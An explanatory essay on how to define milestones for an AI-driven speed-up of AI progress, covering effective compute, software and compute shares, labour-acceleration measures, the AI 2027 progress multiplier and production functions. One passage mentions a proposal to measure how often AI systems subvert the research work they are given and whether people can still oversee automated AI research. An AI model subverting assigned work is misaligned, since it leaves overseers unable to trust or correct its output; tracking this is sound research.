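# Defining milestones for a speed-up of AI progress

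## How compute, data, algorithms and labour combine into AI progress

The rate of AI progress is how quickly the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, improve. For years it depended on people, as companies bought more and faster chips and their researchers found better ways to train models on them. AI systems now do part of the research too, and forecasters and AI companies want to be able to tell when this has made progress two, three or ten times faster than before. A speed-up milestone is a criterion, set in advance, for judging whether such a change has happened.

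Milestones for a speed-up of AI progress are hard to define because progress has several causes: compute, data, algorithms and labour. These grow at different rates, and doubling one of them produces much less than a doubling of overall progress.

### Two layers

The capability of a newly trained frontier model depends on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, and on how well its developers use those operations. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use "software" to mean nearly everything apart from raw computing power: the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the techniques for getting good data, the fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model browse the web or work in a chain with other models. Their example of scaling with little else changed is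 GPT-3, which was basically GPT-2 with far more compute and data. GPT-2 largely babbled, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year.

The second layer consists of the inputs to software progress, which are research labour and experiment compute, the computing power a company spends on testing ideas rather than on the final training run. Researchers think of changes to the training recipe and engineers implement them. They then have to test the changes, because ideas that look good in a small model often disappoint in a large one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.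 Software progress combines with training compute to produce capability. The same chips can serve either layer, so a company can speed up its next model by taking chips away from research for the model after it.

Papers disagree about how much each input to the second layer contributes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models software progress as a function of experiment compute alone. Under that assumption, extra research labour, human or artificial, produces no extra progress, and the paper defends it only as an approximation for a world in which compute is the main bottleneck. Eth and Davidson instead use the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a version that combines compute and labour, with compute making up about two thirds of research spending and growing 3.7x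 a year. Labour grows roughly 2.3x a year, so total research input grows about 3.2x a year.

The inputs to AI progress have been growing steeply, which matters when deciding what past rate of progress to call "normal". Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies has grown 2–3x a year (though they warn that this is a poor proxy for researchers) and that the total supply of chips has grown about 3.3x a year. They also cite work on agriculture and semiconductors, where steady efficiency gains have required ever more research effort because the easy ideas are found first. If the same is true of AI software, its past rate of improvement already reflects years of rapid hiring and chip purchases. If those levelled off, software progress would slow, and AI systems would have to contribute a good deal just to maintain the old pace.

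### Effective compute

To put training compute and software on one scale, analysts convert software gains into compute. Suppose a new training method needs $10^{24}$ operations to reach a capability for which the old method needed $3 \times 10^{24}$. The new method then has an efficiency gain of 3. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute in its newsletter as this gain times the actual training compute:

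$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}$$

A model trained with $10^{25}$ operations under the new method therefore has an effective compute of $3 \times 10^{25}$, the number of operations the old method would have needed to match it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates this gain both as the reduction in compute needed for the same capability and as the increase in capability from the same compute.

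Effective compute is a product, so its growth factors multiply. If compute grows 4x and software grows 3x in a year, effective compute grows 12x. The logarithms of those factors add, and logarithmic growth is a useful measure because capability scores tend to rise by equal steps for equal multiples of compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope that works out at about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks) for every tenfold increase in effective compute, so going from 10x to 100x adds as many points as going from 1x to 10x. "Twice as fast" therefore has to mean twice the logarithmic growth per year, so that one year brings the progress that used to take two.

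The unit can overstate progress when developers use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the original BERT language model with 3% of its training compute. This counts as an efficiency gain of more than thirty times, a figure that leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation also does not by itself let a developer exceed the capabilities of the model being copied. A milestone about the frontier should therefore give such gains little or no credit.

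### The 35-fold year

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has a worked example of the multiplication. The policy set out when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to strengthen its safeguards. Footnote 22, in Appendix C, estimates how fast effective compute at the frontier grew from about 2018 to May 2024. The estimate is the product of a factor for training compute, one for better algorithms, and one for post-training, which is the further training and tuning a model gets after its first long pass over a mass of text.

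| Source of growth | Factor per year | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x | 0.62 | 40% |
| Algorithms | 2.8x | 0.45 | 29% |
| Post-training | 3x | 0.48 | 31% |
| Effective compute | about 35x | 1.55 | 100% |

The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's factors, and the shares are the same whichever logarithm base is used. Algorithms and post-training both count as software, so software accounts for about 60% of the total and compute for 40%.

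These numbers are less reliable than their later use might suggest. Anthropic gives references for the first two factors but calls the third, post-training, an "informal estimate", and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gives no reasoning for it. Excluding post-training lowers the estimated yearly growth from 35x to about 12x and the software share from 60% to 42%. The rates also cover only the period up to spring 2024, before reasoning models made post-training a much larger part of the work at frontier companies.

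### From shares to a speed-up

Write $g_C$ for the baseline growth rate of training compute and $g_S$ for that of software, both in logarithms. Overall progress runs at $g_C + g_S$. Now let compute growth run $a$ times as fast as before and software progress $b$ times as fast. The new overall rate is $a\,g_C + b\,g_S$, and the speed-up is the new rate divided by the old:

$$\frac{a\,g_C + b\,g_S}{g_C + g_S} = (\text{compute share} \times a) + (\text{software share} \times b)$$

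The overall speed-up is a weighted sum of the two separate speed-ups, with each weight equal to that factor's share of progress in the baseline period. The weights stay fixed even though software will make up a larger share of progress once it has accelerated.

With Anthropic's shares, doubling the speed of software progress while compute keeps its old pace makes overall progress about 1.6x faster ($0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.6$). The yearly factors give the same result. Software used to improve 8.4x a year (2.8 times 3), so at double speed it improves 8.4 squared, or about 71x. Multiplied by 4.2x from compute, that is nearly 300x a year, which equals the original 35x raised to the power 1.6. A common mistake is to double the factor itself, from 8.4x to 16.8x, which speeds up overall progress by only about 1.2x. Anyone who defines a milestone as software progress "doubling" therefore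 has to specify whether the speed or the yearly factor doubles.

The same rule gives the software speed-up needed for a given overall speed-up when compute growth is unchanged. For overall progress to be twice as fast, $0.4 + 0.6b$ must equal 2, so software progress has to be about 2.7x faster. In general, an overall speed-up of $G$ requires a software speed-up of $1 + (G-1)/\text{software share}$. A threefold overall speed-up therefore requires software progress to be a little over 4x faster, and a tenfold speed-up requires about 16x.

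Ryan Greenblatt applies the same rule in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research on a claim Anthropic made about its Mythos model. He considers a hypothetical company whose staff gain as much from AI as they would from working four times faster, and guesses that its algorithmic progress would be about 2.15x faster. He attributes two thirds of overall progress to algorithms and one third to training compute, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of $2/3 \times 2.15 + 1/3$, or roughly 1.75x.

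Compute may not keep its old pace while software accelerates. If training compute grew only 2x a year instead of 4.2x, a bit under half its baseline rate, doubling the rate of software progress would speed up overall progress by about 1.4x rather than 1.6x. Compute growth could also speed up. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable models bring in revenue that buys more chips. A company could reach a milestone for overall progress partly through that loop, with its researchers no more productive than before.

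### Why the shares are not fixed facts

Greenblatt's own split has moved. In 2024 he worked with roughly two fifths from algorithms, two fifths from higher spending on training runs and one fifth from cheaper hardware. At the start of April 2026, in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he put the algorithmic part at "perhaps around 60% or 80%", and the Mythos post later that month uses two thirds. The choice changes what a milestone demands:

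| Software share | Where the share comes from | Overall speed-up if software progress doubles | Software speed-up needed to double the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Greenblatt in 2024 | 1.4x | 3.5x |
| 42% | Anthropic, leaving out post-training | 1.4x | 3.4x |
| 60% | Anthropic, all three factors | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 67% | Greenblatt on Mythos, Redwood Research | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| 80% | Greenblatt's upper figure, Redwood Research | 1.8x | 2.3x |

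Some of the movement in the software share may be real. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which would raise that share. But much of the disagreement comes from how analysts classify inputs, especially data. Eth and Davidson count *more* data alongside compute and *better* data as software. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input to capability. In the earlier of his two April posts, Greenblatt lists spending on data next to training compute, outside algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what the literature calls algorithmic progress, and prefers the term "software progress" for that reason. Spending on data is large enough for the classification to matter. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars. When a company buys better data and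 its next model improves, some analysts will record software progress and others a third kind of growth. The broad definition of software, which includes better data, is more practical for a milestone. Progress is usually measured by how much less compute is now needed to reach the same capability, and that measure includes gains from data however they are classified.

Growth in a developer's compute also combines two things, higher spending and chips that do more per dollar. Spending can reach the limit of what investors will fund, while better chips come from hardware research, which AI systems might one day speed up too. That gain would appear in the rule's compute term.

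A deeper problem with the split is that the two terms are not fully independent. Multiplying an efficiency gain by training compute assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function of compute, because some innovations help more in larger training runs. The paper compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage in that comparison was 6.3x at $10^{15}$ operations and 26x at $3 \times 10^{16}$. A company that had adopted the transformer and then only bought more chips would have seen its measured efficiency rise. The evidence is thin, because the experiments were tiny by frontier standards and the paper's conclusions about large models extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. If the effect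 does hold at the frontier, though, some of the 60% should be attributed to compute, because that part would stop if compute stopped growing, and no number of AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would reproduce it.

The growth rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. If compute grows 5x a year, software's share of overall progress is 30% at the low end of that range and 71% at the high end. Doubling overall progress would then take a software speed-up of 4.3x at the low end and 2.4x at the high end. Anyone who infers an overall speed-up from a software speed-up should state the shares next to the result, since two analysts can start from the same software speed-up and reasonably disagree about whether overall progress has doubled.

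### Who writes speed-up milestones, and why

AI companies write these milestones into their safety policies, where reaching one triggers stricter requirements. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it defined as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace within one year. A model that crossed it would have required, at minimum, security strong enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic would also have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

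Forecasters use the same kind of quantity to predict when later events will happen. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses the current speed-up in coding from AI assistance as an input when predicting when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive. Greenblatt writes that if he came to believe Anthropic's staff were getting the equivalent of working four times faster, his median for that milestone would move from four years away to perhaps 1.3. Two of the researchers behind the Cunningham paper work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR (2026) similarly explains that they are interested because assessing the risk from future systems requires knowing how capible those systems will be, and so whether to expect an acceleration.

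Eth and Davidson suggest that governments monitor AI companies' research progress. Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and rapid software progress would let dangerous capabilities appear in models below that threshold.

All of these users need to distinguish a speed-up from recursive self-improvement. As METR's note points out, some people use that phrase for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. Cunningham and colleagues drop it as a technical term and instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. A speed-up milestone requires less. Progress could run at twice its old rate for years, with companies still hiring and buying chips,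 and never become self-sustaining.

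## Choosing which speed-up to count

A claim that AI makes research "twice as fast" can refer to several quantities. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that coding models gave "a 15-20% total factor speed up", while 16 Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 reported an average productivity gain of about 2.5x. Commenters on Greenblatt's Mythos post from Redwood Research cite both figures. The figures need not conflict, because staff can finish their own tasks 2.5 times as fast while the company's models improve only slightly faster than before.

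### Six quantities, from narrow to wide

The share of work done by AI is the fraction of output, such as lines of code or finished tasks, that AI systems produce. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review of that code has become the constraint. This share doesn't show how much faster work is getting done, because if people used to write everything, an 80% AI share could go with five times as much code or with no more code than before. Greenblatt points out that the share is also hard to determine, because people may spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do.

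Current work acceleration is the time that last week's work would have taken without AI, divided by the time it took. METR (2026), in a May note on task substitution, calls this kind of ratio "uplift on new tasks" and compares it with "uplift on old tasks", which uses the work people did before they had AI. Let $t^0_j$ be the hours that task $j$ takes without AI, $t^1_j$ the hours with AI, and $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ how many such tasks people do before and after AI arrives. METR's mathematical companion to the note then gives:

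$$\text{old tasks: } \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad\qquad \text{new tasks: } \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

In METR's example, an engineer writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer writes four documents and eight code changes a day. That output would take twelve hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 1.5x. The original day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 1.33x. The gain in value lies between the two. It is 1.41x if value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, a formula METR uses for illustration.

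Current work acceleration overstates the gain because people shift towards tasks that AI has made quick, and the ratio counts those tasks at the time they would have taken without AI. "Cadillac task" is METR's term for a task that someone does only because AI made it quick. METR (2026) therefore asked about value and speed separately in a survey on AI use. The ordering of the three measures assumes that people know where AI helps them and spend their time accordingly. If they misjudge this, the order can reverse.

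A related mistake is to multiply the speed-up on tasks where people used AI by those tasks' share of all work. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) did something close to this for the whole economy. They estimated a productivity gain of about 17% from an 80% time saving in conversations with Claude and the 11% of work, weighted by wages, in which people regularly use it. METR suspects this is too high, because within each kind of work people bring Claude the parts it handles best. An AI company that extrapolated from its own usage logs would have the same problem.

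Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff to be as productive without AI as it is now. This assumes that the added staff would have the same mix of skills as the current staff and know the company equally well. If the managers of a 200-person company would be indifferent between keeping their AI and replacing it with 200 such employees, the acceleration is 2x.

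Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which everyone would have to speed up all their work, including meetings, to match present productivity without AI. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that for Anthropic with Mythos this factor was 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering alone. The same AI help gets a higher number on the parallel scale than on the serial one, because multiplying the number of workers raises productivity less than multiplying their speed by the same factor. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

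Both labour measures compare the company with an imaginary one that does different work. A reader of the Mythos post on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that sped-up humans would still find it laborious to write code by hand, so they would write less code than today's staff write with AI and do more of other things. Logs of hours or tasks can't show when the two sets of work are worth the same, so somebody has to judge.

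The speed-up of software progress is the rate at which software improves, on a logarithmic scale, divided by its baseline rate. If a company's new methods used to halve the training compute needed for a given capability every six months and now do so every four, the speed-up is 1.5x. This example counts only training compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a full account would also include inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a finished model needs to do its work. A method that reduces the compute needed to run models but not to train them would count as progress only if the measure includes inference efficiency, so a milestone should name the measure it uses.

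The speed-up of overall progress is the growth rate of frontier capability from all causes, divided by its baseline rate. If the best score on a capability index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 20, overall progress is 1.33 times as fast.

### One company in one month

All six quantities can differ widely at the same moment. Suppose a company's researchers split an eight-hour day equally between planning experiments and writing code. A plan takes one hour. A piece of code took five hours before AI and takes one hour now. These times come from METR's more extreme example. The value of a day's work is again the square root of the product of the two outputs. The company's stock of chips for experiments and its compute for training runs have grown no faster than before.

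| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI | 90% | AI writes nine in ten lines of code (assumed) |
| Current work acceleration | 3x | A day's four plans and four pieces of code would take 24 hours without AI |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 4x | Managers judge that it would take four times the staff (assumed) |
| Serial labour acceleration | 2.2x | Value per day rises from 1.8 to 4 |
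| Speed-up of software progress | 1.56x | Greenblatt's rule of thumb for limited experiment compute |
| Speed-up of overall progress | 1.3x | Software share of 60%, compute at its old pace |

The company could truthfully announce that AI writes 90% of its code and that its staff do their work three times as fast, while its models are improving 1.3x as fast as before. The numbers can also move in opposite directions. If the researchers gave up some low-value coding that they do only because AI makes it easy, current work acceleration would fall and their real output would rise. If the company instead doubled the growth rate of compute for its final training runs, overall progress would run about 1.7x as fast as before, and the other five quantities would not change.

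### Greenblatt's definition of 2024

Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, proposed serial labour acceleration as a scale for how capable an AI is. An AI accelerates research labour Y times if it is as useful to an AI company, for the purpose of making more powerful AIs, as having all its employees run Y times faster. He adds several conditions:

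- The company may spend as much on running AI for its staff as it pays them in salaries.
- The staff have had a reasonable time to work the AI into their routines, for example six months, and use it widely. The company does not retrain the AI or find new ways to draw out its abilities in that time.
- The comparison is with staff who have only the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023.
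- Faster research on chips and other hardware does not count.

Without the limit on spending, a model could qualify by solving problems at a price no company would pay. A commenter on the post raised this worry about models that reason for a long time before answering, and thought any definition would have to mention resources. Because the definition allows months for integration, it measures what an AI can offer once people have learned to use it. An AI could be a "3x AI", in Greenblatt's shorthand, before anyone at the company is working faster. His 2026 definition instead measures the help the company is getting now. A milestone that borrows the 2024 wording therefore needs either a waiting period or a forecast.

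Greenblatt decided against using overall progress because he wanted a scale for discussions of misalignment, in which people need to refer to a level of AI capability without first settling other disputes. The effect of a given AI on overall progress depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research, and on how much progress comes from bigger training runs. People who agree about what the AI can do may disagree about both. He estimated at the time that a 3x AI would make overall progress 1.4x to 1.8x faster and a 10x AI would make it 2.8x to 4.6x faster, depending on the compute bottleneck. He also rejected the speed-up of software progress, because it too depends on experiment compute. He concedes that labour acceleration avoids many of these outside factors but not all.

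The post also describes what AI at each level might be like, but those descriptions have held up less well than the definition. Greenblatt guessed that a 3x AI would generally feel as smart as a junior engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new hires. A later comment put OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, at plausibly the 60th percentile of such hires. Yet a year after o3, Greenblatt estimated only a 1.55x speed-up for the far more capable Mythos, which suggests that how smart a model seems is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the work.

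### The case for overall progress

Labour acceleration matters mainly because of what it leads to. Greenblatt says he focuses on AI research because it could bring much faster AI progress and soon much greater capability. Overall progress determines when a dangerous or useful capability arrives. Suppose a government expects AI to be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack after two more years of progress at the old rate. At the imagined company's true overall speed-up of 1.3x, that progress would take about 18 months. An official who used the 3x figure for current work as the speed of overall progress would expect the capability in eight months, and one who assumed nothing had changed would have defences ready about six months late.

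For such a government, the cause of the speed-up is secondary. An extra data centre and an automated research team can bring the date forward by the same amount, and the defences have to be ready either way. A threshold on labour acceleration would not count the speed-up from the data centre.

But overall progress gives little information about whether people or AI systems are doing the research, which matters for a different set of risks. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking both the extent of automation and its effects. Their metrics include how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert the work they are given. The aim is to learn whether people can still oversee AI research as it accelerates, and whether safety research speeds up along with capabilities. If a company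 handed most of its research to AI while compute growth slowed, it could see no overall speed-up, even though its staff would understand less of what went into the next model.

Labour acceleration can also rise months before overall progress does, because a better method raises frontier capability only after a company has trained a model with it. Overall progress is the better headline measure for a milestone used to judge how much time is left to prepare, with labour acceleration as an early warning. If the milestone is about how far AI has taken over research, labour acceleration should come first and overall progress second.

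### Training work that no staff could do

A commenter on Greenblatt's 2024 post doubted that the "faster staff" comparison still makes sense for reasoning models. Companies train these models partly on data that other AI systems generate, and use AI systems to grade their answers. The commenter asked whether a company could build an equally capable model on the same budget if its employees' brains ran twice as fast but they could not use earlier AIs to generate data or grade answers. Perhaps the method would not work, and the company would have to use a much less effective one. In that case, an unremarkable model such as GPT-4.1, if the company had used it for generating or grading, would already have been worth more than doubling the speed of the staff. It would then count as a 2x AI, which nobody intended.

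Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees might do or would typically do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score, involves running AI systems to produce data, and he did not intend to count all of that. He admitted that this restriction made the definition less precise. As a narrower alternative, he suggested that an AI would qualify at X times if it were as useful as making research engineers X times more productive. Trials that compare people with and without AI could in principle measure this, though he thought this definition would be less meaningful in the long run.

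The commenter answered that the narrowed definition could now fail in the opposite direction. An AI might speed up the tasks that people typically do by less than 2x, yet be so good at mass-producing training environments (sets of automatically scored tasks on which a model practises) that AI progress takes off. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term and accepted the narrowed definition for now.

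The exchange also produced an either/or test. AI must double the speed of labour that humans would otherwise do, or overall progress must run more than 1.5x faster, "due to AI usage, or maybe just for whatever reason". Each condition covers cases that the other would miss. On the constants Greenblatt used in 2026, doubling serial labour speeds up overall progress by only about 1.3x, so a company would normally meet the labour condition first. The condition on overall progress would matter mostly in the unusual case that the commenter had in mind.

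If the milestone counts a speed-up for "whatever reason", hiring and chip purchases could meet it with no help from AI. For chips alone to meet it, training compute would have to grow about 25x a year instead of 4.2x, based on Anthropic's shares. If the speed-up must be "due to AI usage", somebody has to work out how much of it AI caused. Anyone who adopts an either/or milestone should say which condition has been met, since a doubling of labour speed and a 1.5x rise in the pace of progress call for different responses.

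### The progress multiplier in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario uses a measure of software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define the progress multiplier by comparing two versions of a leading AI company. One uses AI to speed up its algorithmic work and the other may not use any AI from after 2024 for that purpose. Neither may scale up its compute significantly. If the company without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The forecast gives a value for each of four milestones:

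| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, 30x as fast as the company's best coder, in 30x as many copies as there are human researchers | 5 | Guessed factors that multiply to 5.8 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole research job, at the same speed and in the same numbers | 25 | Two estimates from researcher surveys, 24 and 26 |
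| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research vastly better than the best human's | 250 | A further 10x, from survey answers on research judgement |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | A further 8x, roughly extrapolated |

The value of 5 is low because the superhuman coder removes only one kind of delay. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. The AI helps with those steps mainly by letting researchers move chips quickly between projects, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before a run begins.

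All these values are uncertain. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied guessed factors in the same way for the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417. They judged this too high and relied on surveys instead. One survey had asked five current or former employees of AI companies about overall progress, so they doubled its answers to get a figure for software. In the other estimate, making everyone work 30x faster, which speeds up serial labour, gave a multiplier of 7 rather than 30, because each hour of work then had a thirtieth of the compute. Adding 30x as many workers, which increases parallel labour, raised the multiplier by a further factor of only 3.

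An appendix to the forecast covers AI-made training data. The company without AI may still use AI systems in a "static role", for generating synthetic data, for distillation, or as the subjects of experiments. It may not use them to improve the training process or to design and run experiments. Building better training environments counts towards the multiplier, so the measure would include the AI contribution that Greenblatt's commenter worried about. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their clarifications inelegant and invite improvements.

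They also set the size of the imaginary human workforce by projecting past trends at a fictional leading company. If they used each company's actual staff, the multiplier of a company that dismissed researchers whom AI had made redundant would rise sharply with no change in its AI, because the version of the company without AI would have fewer people to do the work. Any milestone that compares a company with itself minus AI has the same problem.

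A multiplier of 5 means that software is improving five times as fast as humans alone would improve it at that moment. The human-only rate may have fallen as the easier ideas ran out. If it had fallen to half its historical level, a multiplier of 5 would mean software progress at 2.5 times the historical pace. Forecasters can use the multiplier to describe what AI contributes, but a milestone defined against a past period needs the rate of progress relative to that period.

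People who work on frontier models sometimes confuse these quantities. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the AI 2027 team asked a few current and former researchers at frontier companies how much AI assistance was already multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress. Five answers ranged from just over 1.05x to 2x, with a median of 1.2x. The team concluded from other answers on the form that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between faster labour and faster progress. On Greenblatt's rule of thumb, labour that is 1.2x faster makes software progress only about 1.1x faster, so a respondent who gave the labour figure would have reported about twice the actual gain. The team also defined the baseline inconsistently, excluding AI from after 2022 in one place, after 2023 in another and after 2024 in a third.

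Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have since lowered their estimates of these early gains. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, in significant part because they expected less of a speed-up in AI research before that point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also lowers the estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research when the AI 2027 scenario began. The forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift, the speed-up in coding alone, when predicting their Automated Coder milestone. They find it easier to say what coding uplift full automation would require than what time horizon or revenue it would require. Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift was 2x in August 2026, and he expects about 20x when AI can replace the human coders. However, a coding uplift of 20x would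 not show how much faster the models themselves were improving.

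## Converting faster research labour into faster AI progress

Comparing a speed-up in research labour with a milestone for overall AI progress takes two conversions. The first converts the labour speed-up into a speed-up of software progress. The second converts that into a speed-up of overall progress, using the weighted sum of software and compute. Analysts disagree most about the first conversion. AI can make a company's staff far more productive while its stock of chips stays the same, and nobody knows how much a shortage of chips then slows research.

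### What happens when only labour grows

A production function is a formula that calculates output from inputs. Here the inputs are research labour, $L$, and experiment compute, $E$, and the output is the speed of software progress, $S$. Each is a multiple of what the company would have without AI help. If AI has the same effect as making the staff work four times faster, $L$ is 4. $E$ stays at 1 even as the company buys more chips, as long as it would have bought them without AI help.

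In the Mythos post from Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that if labour speed and experiment compute both rise X-fold, software progress runs X times faster. Twice as many chips are worth somewhat less than chips that run twice as fast, but he doubts this matters much in practice. The assumption doesn't cover the case where only labour speed rises, and the common formulas give different answers for it.

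The Cobb-Douglas function raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

$$S = L^{a} \times E^{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.55$, every doubling of labour makes software progress 1.46x faster, whether it is the first doubling or the tenth. Enough labour could therefore in principle produce any speed-up on a fixed stock of chips.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, adds a parameter $\rho$ for how well one input can stand in for the other:

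$$S = \left[a L^{\rho} + (1-a) E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

As $\rho$ approaches zero, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. When $\rho$ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and software progress approaches a ceiling of $(1-a)^{1/\rho}$. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), write the same function in terms of the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Compute and labour are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

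Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it gives the speed-up of a program when only part of it runs faster. If a share $a$ of the work becomes $L$ times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes $1/\left((1-a) + a/L\right)$ times faster. Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that this formula is a weighted harmonic mean, which makes it the CES function with $\rho = -1$. Under this law, a team that spends 45% of its time waiting for experiments, with nothing useful to do meanwhile, can never become more than 2.2x faster.

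The table uses these formulas with $a = 0.55$ and no extra compute. The last column assumes that software accounts for two thirds of overall progress, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires software progress to be 2.5x as fast.

| Formula | Software progress with 4x labour | Software progress with 30x labour | Ceiling for software progress | Labour needed for 2x overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
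| Cobb-Douglas | 2.15x | 6.5x | None | 5.3x |
| CES, $\rho = -0.2$ | 2.04x | 4.9x | 54x | 6.1x |
| CES, $\rho = -0.4$ | 1.95x | 3.7x | 7.4x | 7.7x |
| Amdahl's law | 1.70x | 2.1x | 2.2x | Out of reach |

With 4x labour, the formulas give answers too close for any existing measurement of software progress to distinguish, but with 30x labour the answers differ by a factor of three. Under Amdahl's law with these weights, labour alone could never reach a milestone of 2x overall progress, however good the AI became.

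### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold. His formula is labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With 4x serial labour acceleration and unchanged compute, software progress speeds up by

$$4^{0.55} \times 1^{0.45} \approx 2.15$$

With his software share of two thirds, overall progress then runs roughly 1.75x as fast as before. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take 2.5x faster software progress, which requires $2.5^{1/0.55}$, or about 5.3x, as much labour. His actual guess for Mythos is a serial acceleration of 1.55x, which would make overall progress only about 1.2x as fast.

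He is unsure of the exponents and calls labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible". The table shows the result for each, using both his present software share and the two fifths he used in 2024.

| Labour exponent | Software share | Software progress with 4x labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour needed for 2x overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2/3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 21x |
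| 0.55 | 2/3 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 3.7x |
| 0.3 | 2/5 | 1.52x | 1.21x | 65x |
| 0.55 | 2/5 | 2.15x | 1.46x | 10x |
| 0.7 | 2/5 | 2.64x | 1.66x | 6.0x |

So a company whose staff really had become 4x as productive might already have doubled overall progress, or might be a long way from it. (The 65x is beyond the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula, and means little more than "a great deal".)

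The exponent can be estimated from how companies spend their research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company divides its budget efficiently, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of spending. If an extra dollar of chips produced more progress than an extra dollar of salaries, the company would move money to chips until both produced the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, 2x overall progress would require nearly 16x the labour.

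That is probably too pessimistic for serial labour. Spending on salaries buys parallel labour, which is worth less than serial labour. A company that can't find enough good researchers at any salary would also spend less on labour than labour is worth to it. So the spending share is better read as a lower bound, which is compatible with Greenblatt's 0.55.

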